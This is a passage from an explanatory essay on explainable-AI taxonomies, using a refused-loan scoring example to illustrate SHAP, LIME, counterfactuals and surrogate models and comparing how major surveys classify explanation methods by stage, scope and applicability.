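# Explainable AI Taxonomies and Social Transparency: What the Main Frameworks Distinguish and Where They Disagree

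## What do explainable-AI frameworks try to organise?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the effort to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its tools are explanation methods, which produce information meant to help a person understand a model or one of its outputs. The model is the part of the system that turns inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, into an output, such as a credit score. Researchers have published so many explanation methods that there is now a separate literature on how to classify them, and researchers do not always agree on what they are classifying.

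Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the aim of explainable AI to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language people could read. They date the abbreviation XAI to 2004. Expert systems appeared between those dates. These programs applied rules drawn from human specialists, so a user who doubted a conclusion could in principle look up the rule behind it.

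Machine learning replaced readable rules with numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A deep neural network has millions of these numbers, each interacting with many others. Lundberg and Lee (2017) noted in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) described a practical consequence in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review written for the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Business analysts who use a simple weighted formula can convince the executives who must approve it and defend the results to shareholders and regulators, but they can no longer do so with a deep network.

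Researchers use the term "black box" for two different problems. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* applies it both to models whose workings an observer cannot access and to models whose workings are open but too complex to follow. For example, a secret formula with three inputs is a black box to the customer because it is hidden, while a published neural network is one to nearly everybody because it is too complex.

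Methods and surveys both multiplied after about 2016. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, covers only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but the yearly numbers grow after that. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) gathered 58 papers on the field's open problems, most of them surveys. Four of the 58 dated from 2017, 12 from 2018, 10 from 2019, 22 from 2020 and 10 from 2021, up to mid-February. By 2021 there were enough surveys for Schwalbe and Finzel to review more than 50 of them. Some of this growth may reflect a change in vocabulary, since earlier authors could have done similar work under other names, but it also had real causes. The two best-known general-purpose methods, LIME and SHAP, appeared in 2016 and 2017, and DARPA's programme made the term XAI popular. The European Union's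 General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and many commentators read it as creating a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, denied that it contains any legally binding right of that kind.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

Three terms recur throughout this literature. These are rough definitions, since more precise usage varies. Transparency is the availability of information about a system. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works or what its output means. Explainability is the capacity to give someone an account of why the model produced that output.

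*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency as a property of the model, "the opposite of opacity". Lipton divides it into simulatability (a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time), decomposability (each input and parameter has a plain meaning) and algorithmic transparency (the behaviour of the training procedure is well understood). Mittelstadt uses the word for something outside the model. Transparency in this sense requires "information about the institutions and people that create and use AI systems". A lender that publishes its scoring formula is transparent by Lipton's standard, but can still fail Mittelstadt's if nobody outside knows who chose the formula or how they tested it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), which Lipton co-wrote, calls the term "overburdened" and lists seven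 definitions in circulation, some about the collection of consumer data and others about reproducing a system's performance.

Interpretability and explainability also lack agreed definitions. Saeed and Omlin compare three published distinctions between the terms and show that they do not match. In one, interpretability is "a property related to an explanation" and explainability is the broader term, covering every action taken to explain. In another, interpretability is itself "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms". In Saeed and Omlin's own definition, explainability provides insights to a particular audience for a particular need, and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. Interpretability in this sense depends on the audience, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel tie it to the model, requiring that a person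 be able to understand the model's purpose and explain its decisions.

In *GFGE*, a proposal for recording the steps by which a method produces an explanation, Zhong (2026) still finds three views of how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable but not the other way round, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. As a result, a claim to have "improved interpretability" could concern the model, the explanation or the person reading it. Lipton's advice that anyone making such a claim should first fix a specific definition still seems right.

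### A refused loan

The methods themselves are easier to grasp than the vocabulary, at least on a small case. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 1 × debt

Income and debt are in tens of thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 3 or more. One applicant earns 40,000, has missed two payments and owes 10,000. The score is 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, so the lender refuses. The average applicant also earns 40,000, has missed no payments and owes 20,000, which gives a score of 6.

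The formula is a simplified example, but it resembles models used in practice. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which also weights its inputs and adds them up, and that the company cited interpretability as a reason.

The simplest explanation is the formula itself. Its three weights are a global explanation, meaning they describe the model's behaviour as a whole. Each missed payment lowers the score by three points, whoever the applicant is. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But nobody can hold three hundred weights in mind at once, and Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A weight can also change depending on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association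 between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

A refused loan applicant probably cares more about that refusal than about the lender's general policy. An explanation of a single output is called a local explanation. Its most common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, measured against a reference. The calculation is short when the reference is the average applicant.

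| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 4 | 2 × (4 − 4) = 0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −3 × (2 − 0) = −6 |
| Debt | 1 | 2 | −1 × (1 − 2) = +1 |

The contributions add up to −5, the difference between the applicant's score of 1 and the average of 6. Debt has a negative weight in the formula, but it counts in the applicant's favour because this applicant owes less than average. The contributions also depend on the background population used for comparison. If the same applicant is compared with a wealthier group that earns 60,000 on average, with missed payments and debt as before, income contributes −4 instead of nothing. Zhong therefore treats the background population as something an analyst has to record before anyone can interpret the attribution.

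### What SHAP computes

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is Lundberg and Lee's general version of this arithmetic. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) compares the features to the players and the prediction to the payout. Each feature receives a share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

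For the lender's formula the division is trivial, since each input acts separately. It is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the lender took a further 2 points from anyone who had missed a payment and also owed 20,000 or more. Neither score would change, because the refused applicant owes too little to trigger the penalty and the average applicant has missed no payments. But the effect of each input would now depend on the order in which the refused applicant's details replace the average applicant's. If the missed payments go in first, the score drops by 8, because the average debt of 20,000 triggers the penalty, and the lower debt then raises it by 3. If the debt goes in first, it raises the score by 1, and the missed payments then lower it by 6. SHAP averages over every possible order, which gives −7 for missed payments and +2 for debt, still a total of −5.

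(Strictly, SHAP fills in the missing details with an expectation over a population rather than with one average person. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear formula with independent inputs this reduces to the weight times the distance from the average, as in the table.)

The method is attractive because Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of contributions meets three conditions together: the contributions, added to the starting value, reproduce the model's output; an absent input gets zero; and if the model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same, its contribution does not shrink. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of input combinations doubles with every input added. Software therefore usually approximates the contributions. The proof concerns how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen the reference, and does not help with that choice.

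### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed it for people subject to automated decisions, and they illustrate it with a refused loan. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant here would score 4 and the lender would approve the loan. With two missed payments but an income of 50,000, the score would be exactly 3, which is also enough for approval. Clearing the debt alone would bring the score only to 2, which is too low, but clearing it and earning 45,000 would be enough.

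It is not obvious which of these the lender should report. Wachter and colleagues use "closest possible world" to mean the smallest change that yields the desired result, but there is no natural way to compare the size of a missed payment with that of 10,000 of income. They also point out that the closest change may not be the most helpful one, and that several different counterfactuals often serve a person better. Here, the applicant cannot undo a past missed payment but might be able to raise their income.

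Counterfactuals and attributions can give different impressions of the same refusal. In the table, income contributed nothing, so an applicant could fairly conclude that it had no bearing on the decision. Yet a higher income would have reversed the decision. Both statements are true of the formula, because the attribution compares the applicant with other people, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with the threshold. Neither measures creditworthiness. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and so their score, by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not change their ability to repay.

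### Similar cases and stand-in models

Example-based explanation justifies a decision by pointing to a similar earlier one, as lenders and doctors often do. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Suppose the lender's files include someone who earned 40,000, had missed two payments and owed 20,000, and who was refused with a score of 0. The files might also include an applicant identical to the present one except for having missed a single payment, who scored 4 and got the loan. Each past case differs from the present one by one unit in the recorded figures, but the refused case is closer by the lender's own score. The technique Lipton describes for neural networks also uses the model to judge similarity, by finding the past cases whose internal representations in the network are nearest to that of the new case.

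Everything so far assumes that someone can read the formula, or at least has full use of the model. If the lender keeps the formula secret, an outsider can build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the hidden one. This is easy when the lender reveals scores. Raising the applicant's income by one unit raises the score by 2, removing one missed payment raises it by 3, and removing the debt raises it by 1, so three queries recover all the weights. When the lender reveals only approvals and refusals, the outsider has to guess at a pattern, perhaps "two or more missed payments means refusal". That rule matches every decision for applicants who earn 40,000 and owe no more than 20,000. It fails for someone who earns 50,000, owes 10,000 and has missed two payments, because the lender approves that loan.

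LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes a method out of surrogates that hold only nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps. The procedure generates many altered versions of the case and runs each through the model. It weights the results so that versions close to the original count for more, and then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to those weighted results. The fitted weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

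L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* imitates the original model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model; the field's word for this is model-agnostic.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. For one message, LIME's explanation included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. A person could spot this flaw at once from the explanation, but not from the accuracy figure.

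One obvious weakness of LIME is the choice of neighbourhood. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting process introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves accept that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear approximation, meaning one that matches what the model actually does.

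### Two kinds of framework

Most frameworks classify these methods. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy records, among many finer traits, whether a method needs access to the model's internals and whether it explains one output or the whole model. If the lender keeps its formula secret, an analyst could use the taxonomy to rule out every method that needs the formula. Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately leave out the analysis of particular uses, including the background of the person who receives the explanation. They argue that nobody can state sensible requirements without first knowing which properties methods can have. That is reasonable, but it postpones the question of whether the applicant needed an attribution at all.

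Other frameworks describe the situation in which people use an explanation. Mittelstadt reports one from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute with six categories: the rationale for a decision, responsibility for the system, the data behind the decision, and the steps taken to address fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. SHAP and LIME mainly help explain the rationale. Zhong cites another framework, by Wang and colleagues, based on which explanations each stakeholder needs at each stage of a system's life. Social transparency also belongs in this group. It shows, beside an AI output, who did what with earlier outputs, when and why.

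A list that Mueller and colleagues take from the computer scientist Ed Felten shows the gap between the two approaches. Felten separated four complaints about algorithms: they may be confidential, too complex, unreasonable or unjust. Publishing the lender's formula deals with confidentiality, and an attribution can help with complexity. But suppose the applicant missed both payments while in hospital. The arithmetic is correct and the applicant may understand it, but that leaves open whether those two payments ought to count for six points, whether a loan officer may override the score, and what the officer's colleagues did the last time such a case came up.

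## How do the main surveys sort explanation methods?

Most surveys sort explanation methods by stage, scope and applicability. Stage separates models that people can understand by design (ante hoc) from models that need a separate explanation after training (post hoc). Scope is how much an explanation covers, from one output to the model's whole behaviour. Applicability is the range of models a method works on. Many surveys also sort by other properties, mainly the form of the explanation, the type of problem and the type of data.

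Practitioners can use these properties to rule out methods. For instance, a lender that already uses a neural network cannot use an explanation that depends on having chosen a simpler model. But quite a few methods fall between two classes, and even the small loan example contains several.

### Stage

The lender's formula is an ante hoc explanation, since anyone who can read it can see how the lender reaches a score. SHAP and LIME are post hoc because they are applied to a finished model. Lipton associates transparent models with the question "how does the model work?" and post hoc explanations with "what else can the model tell me?" He sees one clear advantage in post hoc methods: a developer can keep an accurate but opaque model and still learn something about it. He also calls the division "not absolute", because some post hoc techniques are meant to show what a model's parameters do,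 which is part of how the model works.

The loan example also shows that explanations from different stages can have the same content. The weights 2, −3 and −1 are an ante hoc explanation if the lender publishes the formula, but a post hoc one if the lender keeps it secret and an outsider recovers them by querying the model. Stage therefore describes how somebody obtained an explanation. The difference still matters because the outsider had to assume that the formula was linear and could have been wrong.

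Readable rules can also be either ante hoc or post hoc explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM toolkit that includes an algorithm for learning a short set of rules directly from data. If a bank uses those rules to make its decisions, they are an ante hoc explanation. The bank could instead keep a complex model and train the same algorithm on that model's predictions. The rules would be just as readable, but they would be a post hoc explanation of the complex model and could describe it inaccurately.

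Arya and colleagues put models that produce their own explanations in a separate class, "self-explaining". One method in their toolkit learns from past loan decisions and the reasons loan officers wrote down, then returns both a decision and a reason for each new applicant. The explanation is not post hoc in the usual sense, because it doesn't require another procedure afterwards. But a person may still be unable to follow how the model arrived at either the decision or the reason.

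Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts at some step of a neural network's calculation, are harder to classify. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for models that analyse images of tissue, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) count attention as intrinsic, their word for ante hoc, because the network computes the weights while producing its output. The weights can still mean little to a pathologist, even though they are part of the calculation. The review discusses attention alongside heat-map methods that are typically post hoc, a grouping that Innani, You and colleagues say they chose for convenience.

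### Degrees of transparency

Ante hoc models differ a good deal in how much of them a person can understand. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) argue for a continuous spectrum of understanding instead of two classes, and illustrate it with decision trees of different sizes. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a decision. A tree for loan applications with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a thousand end points, but each application passes through only ten questions. A loan officer could therefore follow every individual decision without understanding the whole tree.

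The usual way to subdivide this side is by Lipton's three levels: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Because of cases like the large tree, Lipton suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's size and the other on the computation needed for a single output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still uses the three levels and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

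A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), treats the levels as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not quite follow from Lipton's definitions. If the lender published its formula as 2A − 3B − C without revealing what the letters stand for, anyone could calculate a score from three numbers, so the formula would be simulatable. But it would not be decomposable, because Lipton excludes models with anonymous inputs, and no part of this formula has a plain meaning.

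The third level, algorithmic transparency, has changed more. Lipton's example is a linear model, whose training can be proved to converge to a single solution even on new data. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) uses the term for understanding the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Its example is a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* likewise requires that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that would include a neural network with public weights, since anyone could check every multiplication. Lipton, by contrast, says that deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency because nobody can guarantee in advance that its training procedures will work on a new problem. Readers therefore need to check whether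 a claim of algorithmic transparency concerns a model's training or its use.

### Scope

The lender's three weights together are clearly global, and the attribution for the refused applicant is clearly local. A single weight is harder to classify, because the −3 for each missed payment applies to every applicant but covers only one of the three inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) handles this by dividing global interpretability into two kinds. Holistic interpretability means understanding the whole model at once, which corresponds to Lipton's simulatability, and modular interpretability means understanding one part at a time, which corresponds to his decomposability. The distinction hardly matters for a formula with three inputs, but with three hundred, only modular interpretability may be achievable.

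Other explanations cover a group of cases. The outsider's rule, "two or more missed payments means refusal", covers many refusals but far less than the whole model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule, or one path through a decision tree, as an example of a local explanation. That is reasonable for explaining one refusal, but the same rule applies to everybody who meets its conditions.

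For tissue images, Innani and colleagues place a different kind of middle level, regional or slide, between local and global. A single slide can contain billions of pixels, so models usually work on small patches of it. Their written definition, however, counts a single slide as local. The scheme seems to involve two scales, one for how much of an image the explanation covers and the other for how many patients.

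How well a local explanation applies to the next case depends on the model. In the lender's original formula, another missed payment always lowers the score by three points, so one applicant's attribution is a fair guide to the next applicant's. Lipton warns that this is not true of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

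### Applicability

Model-specific methods use information from inside the model, unlike model-agnostic methods such as LIME. Innani and colleagues give the example of gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input or an intermediate value. These methods depend on the type of model, though the type can be broad. A method that needs gradients may work on many kinds of neural networks but not on a decision tree.

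The distinction depends on both what access the analyst needs and which models the method can explain. These two criteria usually classify a method the same way, but the loan example is an exception. Recovering the lender's weights took only three queries and no access to the formula, which suggests a model-agnostic method, but it worked only because the formula was linear. With the extra penalty for applicants who combine missed payments with high debt, the weights recovered from the same three queries would have been wrong for some applicants.

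Sokol and Flach make a related objection to post hoc methods that are promoted as universal. An analyst can technically apply such a method to any model, but it will not suit every model equally well, and its explanations may not match what the model does. For tissue images, for example, perturbation methods, which change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output, can explain even a commercial model whose internals are secret. But according to Innani and colleagues, some of these methods need thousands of runs for one slide, and blanking out a patch creates an image that no longer looks like tissue. The model's output for such an image may reveal little about how it processes real ones.

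An outsider may be unable to use a model-agnostic method. Guidotti and colleagues found too little work on whether the analyst may query the model at will and whether the analyst knows all the features it uses, so they left both questions aside. A refused loan applicant would probably have neither the access nor the knowledge. LIME needs scores for many altered versions of the application, which most lenders will not provide.

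Innani and colleagues describe stage, scope and applicability as independent, meaning that a method's category on one does not determine its category on another. This holds for scope but is harder to accept for stage and applicability, because an explanation that is part of a model's own calculation can hardly rely on inputs and outputs alone. Two other surveys avoid this problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide only post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, list self-explainable methods as a third option alongside model-agnostic and model-specific ones.

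### The loan explanations in one table

The table places the explanations from the loan example along these dimensions, with a column for the form each one takes.

| Explanation | Stage | Scope | Applicability | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights: 2, −3, −1 | Ante hoc | Global | Model-specific (linear formulas) | Numbers |
| The same weights, recovered by queries | Post hoc | Global | Needs only outputs, but works only on linear formulas | Numbers |
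| Attribution: income 0, missed payments −6, debt +1 | Post hoc | Local | Model-agnostic in SHAP's general form | Numbers |
| "With one missed payment you would have been approved" | Post hoc | Local | Model-agnostic if found by trying out inputs | Text |
| A similar past applicant | Post hoc | Local | Model-agnostic if judged by the recorded figures; model-specific if judged by the model's internal representations | A past record |
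| "Two or more missed payments means refusal" | Post hoc | A group of applicants | Model-agnostic | A rule |

The attribution and the counterfactual match on the three shared dimensions of stage, scope and applicability. Arya and colleagues also put SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals in a single class, local post hoc explanations based on features. But the attribution and the counterfactual gave different impressions of how much income mattered, and someone who chose a method by the three dimensions alone could end up with either.

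### Form, problem and data

Vilone and Longo sort methods first by the format of the explanation (numbers, rules, text, visualisations or a mixture) and then by applicability. Their chapter on text contains only model-specific methods, most prominently for neural networks. The chapters on numbers, rules and visualisations also include model-agnostic ones, a difference that a list sorted by scope would have hidden.

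Sorting explanations by form is sometimes arbitrary because form is easy to change. The lender could print the attribution as three numbers or draw it as three bars. Other changes of form affect what a reader can do with the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues note that anyone can rewrite a decision tree as a list of if-then rules. In the tree, each case ends at exactly one point, and a feature's position near the top suggests its importance, which the text of a rule doesn't show. When a method learns rules separately, two of them can also apply to the same person and give opposite answers. Putting the rules in order and using the first that fits removes the conflict, but then a reader has to know the earlier rules to understand a later one.

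Guidotti and colleagues first sort explanation methods by the problem someone wants to solve, and they distinguish four such problems. In their notation, *b* is the black box and *D* is a set of data.

- In model explanation, the task is to find a procedure *f* such that *f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*, where *c* is an understandable model that imitates *b* as a whole.
- In outcome explanation, *c* needs to be understandable only locally, and an explanation *e* of a particular case *x* must follow from it.
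- In inspection, *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v*, where *v* is a visual representation of how *b* behaves. Nobody builds a substitute model.
- In transparent box design there is no black box, and the task is to learn an understandable model directly from *D*.

The first three start from an existing black box. Much of this scheme restates stage and scope, since transparent box design is ante hoc, model explanation is post hoc and global, and outcome explanation is post hoc and local. Inspection is the exception because it is defined by the form of its result. A typical example is the partial dependence plot, a curve of the average output as one input varies. For the lender's formula, the plot for missed payments would be a straight line that falls three points per missed payment. This plot contains the same information as the published weight but counts as inspection because it is a picture.

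Counterfactuals fit the informal description of outcome explanation because they concern the reasons for one decision. They fit the formal definition less well, because it requires a local model that imitates the black box. A counterfactual such as "With one missed payment you would have been approved" describes a single altered case and contains no model.

Three years later, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria et al., 2021) kept essentially the same categories but grouped the methods by type of data. Schwalbe and Finzel count more than 60 methods in that survey, for tables, images and text. This arrangement suits practitioners, who generally know what data their model takes before they know anything about explanation methods. The type of data also affects what an explanation can refer to. Guidotti and colleagues point out that people easily understand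 images and text, but not the long lists of numbers a model receives in their place. For example, an applicant can make sense of a weight on "income" but would learn very little from a weight on one pixel.

Tissue images are also a borderline case for data type. Some models take measurements from the image, such as the area of cell nuclei, rather than the pixels themselves. SHAP can then divide the prediction among nuclei, glands or regions, so the explanation resembles one for a table even though the original data is an image. Innani and colleagues add that the explanation's faithfulness depends on how those features are defined, so an error in finding the nuclei would carry over into an explanation that still looks clear.

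### What each survey is for

Schwalbe and Finzel complain that many taxonomies serve only as a survey's chapter structure. The complaint seems partly fair, since Guidotti and colleagues give each of their four problems a section, and Vilone and Longo do the same with output formats. A chapter structure has to put each paper in one place, but someone choosing a method may need to know many things about it.

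*Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, by Adadi and Berrada, sorts methods by the complexity of the model, the scope of the explanation and the method's dependence on the type of model. Complexity serves the same purpose as stage here, since simple models can be understandable as they are and complex ones need a post hoc method. Sokol and Flach's earlier *Explainability Fact Sheets* is a form to fill in for one method at a time, with more than 30 attributes under five headings: functions, operation, usability, safety and validation.

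| Work | Year | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | 2016 | Conceptual argument, without a systematic search | Make claims about interpretability more precise |
| Guidotti and colleagues | 2018 | A review citing more than 110 works | Help researchers find methods for a given problem |
| Adadi and Berrada | 2018 | 381 papers | Give an overview of the research field |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | 2019 | About 400 contributions | Introduce newcomers to the field and promote responsible AI |
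| Arya and colleagues | 2019 | Eight algorithms in IBM's toolkit, plus common classes of method | Help people choose a method |
| Sokol and Flach's fact sheets | 2020 | One method per sheet | Assess and compare methods |
| Vilone and Longo | 2021 | About 170 peer-reviewed publications, plus others from their references | Classify methods by output format |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | 2021 | More than 70 surveys, over 50 of them in detail | Provide one complete taxonomy for beginners, practitioners and researchers |

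The size of a survey's corpus is a poor measure of how well its categories work. Lipton had almost no corpus, yet his short paper became a base for many later taxonomies, as Schwalbe and Finzel acknowledge. The larger searches also have limits. Vilone and Longo took their first set of papers from Google Scholar, where they found only the first ten pages of results relevant, and then followed the references. They excluded work that had not passed peer review and techniques, such as general data visualisation, that can help people understand a model but were not designed as explanations. Schwalbe and Finzel also used Google Scholar, scanning the first 300 titles for each search. Both procedures probably favour well-known work, though following references should recover some of the rest.

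Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arranged their material as a tree. The first split, by stage, separates transparent models, which they describe with Lipton's levels, from post hoc methods, which they divide by applicability. They give deep learning a second taxonomy, with classes such as explanations of individual layers and explanations through attention. A single scheme evidently did not suit both a linear formula and a deep network. The drawback of a tree is that its first split takes priority over all the others, so a reader who wants to explain one decision has to look in several branches.

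Arya and colleagues also use a tree, but they designed it for choosing a method, and each fork is a question for the person who needs the explanation. The first question is whether a fixed explanation is enough or the person wants to ask follow-up questions. The next is whether the data or the model needs explaining, and the one after that is whether the explanation should be local or global. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change would choose a fixed explanation of the model that is local, post hoc and in terms of features. These choices lead to a method that looks for small differences that would have altered the result. Arya and colleagues put a question mark on branches for which the toolkit has no method.

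None of these questions covers applicability, but in the toolkit's software Arya and colleagues separate post hoc methods that need only a model's predictions from those that need its internals. The method they suggest for the refused applicant needs the internals, so the tree could lead an outside adviser to a method that only the bank can run.

Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge these schemes. They found that each of the more detailed surveys had aspects the others lacked, which is a reason to combine them. Their taxonomy has three main parts: what needs explaining, the procedure that explains it, and the measures for evaluating the result. Stage, scope and applicability are just a few of its many entries. That detail helps when comparing two similar methods, but a newcomer would probably get further at first with IBM's handful of questions.

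Some properties that reviewers considered important never became categories. Guidotti and colleagues list a person's expertise and the time they have to read an explanation as dimensions of interpretability. But only a few of the papers they reviewed took expertise into account, and none reported real experiments on reading time, so there was little work to sort by either property.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

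Recent surveys keep the core categories and extend them in different directions. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues argue that most existing work explains only the model's output. They add five other components to explain: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the quality of the model and the channel through which people receive the explanation. The familiar methods mostly fall under output. The survey also lists 112 questions that different users might have about the six components.

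In the loan example, every explanation in the first table concerns how the formula treats an applicant. None shows whether the lender's records of missed payments were accurate, why the lender left out savings, or how often people with a score of 1 repay. The wider scheme includes these questions, under data, set-up and model quality, and they may matter more to the applicant than the exact size of a contribution. But including them makes the idea of explanation much looser, because good records and ordinary testing could answer many of them without any explanation method in the usual sense.

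Innani and colleagues instead adapt the core to a single field. They reviewed over 100 studies of tissue images and report that most methods are post hoc, model-specific and local. Because the three shared dimensions put most of the field's methods in one class, the review adds five families, based on whether a method uses gradients and other internal signals, altered inputs, measurable features, concepts or examples. Concept-based methods explain a prediction in terms that a pathologist would use, such as dead tissue or the shape of glands. Some test how sensitive a trained model is to such a concept, while others build the concepts into the model as a step before the diagnosis, so this family includes both post hoc and built-in methods. The review then recommends methods for each of five clinical questions.

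## Why do surveys put the same method in different classes?

Most disagreements between surveys come from giving one class two names or from treating overlapping classes as alternatives. Surveys only occasionally disagree about what a method does. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) looked at eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found all of these problems. He picked papers he considered representative rather than searching systematically, and his selection included those by Barredo Arrieta, Belle and Papantonis, Sokol and Flach, and Vilone and Longo.

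### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith sorts the taxonomies into four groups and suggests an audience for each. The first group, functioning-based taxonomies, classifies methods by how they get information out of a model. For example, Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate methods that test how a model responds to small changes to an input from methods that use the model's internal structure. Speith thinks functioning-based taxonomies best serve people who want to develop new methods.

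A result-based taxonomy sorts methods by what the user receives. Speith's three classes are feature importance, surrogate models and examples. McDermid and colleagues (2021) mostly follow this approach, although Speith lists no surrogate class in their taxonomy. Speith thinks result-based taxonomies help people choose a method for an application, because those people usually know what sort of explanation their users need. He adds that surrogate models are for readers with a solid background in machine learning. That seems too general, since a surrogate can be a rule as simple as "two or more missed payments means refusal".

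The conceptual approach classifies methods along separate dimensions, mainly stage, scope and applicability. Speith recommends it for getting an overview of the field and for work across disciplines, since anyone can add a dimension. But he thinks readers lose the overview when there are too many dimensions, as in Sokol and Flach's scheme, which has 30 or more.

Mixed taxonomies first divide methods by stage and applicability, then divide post hoc methods into four classes: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, and Angelov and colleagues (2021) all use versions of this scheme. Speith considers mixed taxonomies best for newcomers because the papers cover so many methods, but he also warns that they give the "highly misleading" impression that the four classes are equally important and mutually exclusive.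 Newcomers are probably the least likely to notice the problem, so his recommendation is hard to accept without the warning.

### Why "local" and "visual" are not alternatives

The four classes in a mixed taxonomy are based on different criteria. "Local" describes how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, and "visual" describes what it looks like. A heat map that marks the pixels behind one diagnosis is both local and visual, so surveys can put it in either class.

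LIME can belong to all four classes because it fits a simpler model, reports the importance of each input, explains a single case and often presents the result as a chart. Some mixed taxonomies also leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch. Speith finds no basis for this, because model-specific methods that use a network's gradients often produce heat maps for single images, which are both visual and local explanations.

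The table shows how four of the surveys classify five methods, according to Speith. A dash means that he lists no class.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, perturbation-based | Surrogate |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – |
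| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, perturbation-based | Leveraging structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, gradient-based | Local perturbations |

### LIME

"Surrogate model" and "simplification" are two names for the same class. Speith dislikes the second term because readers might think it means simplifying the original model, which is a different technique.

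Feature importance is a separate class from surrogate models, but the two overlap. Applied to the lender's scores with all three inputs, LIME would return weights close to 2 for income, −3 for missed payments and −1 for debt. An analyst could use these weights as a small model to predict a similar applicant's score, or to see that one missed payment counts for more than one unit of income or debt. The class still matters because readers are likely to check whether a surrogate predicts nearby scores well, but whether an importance measure identifies the inputs the model relies on. If two inputs always rise and fall together, a surrogate can give the credit to the wrong one and still predict well.

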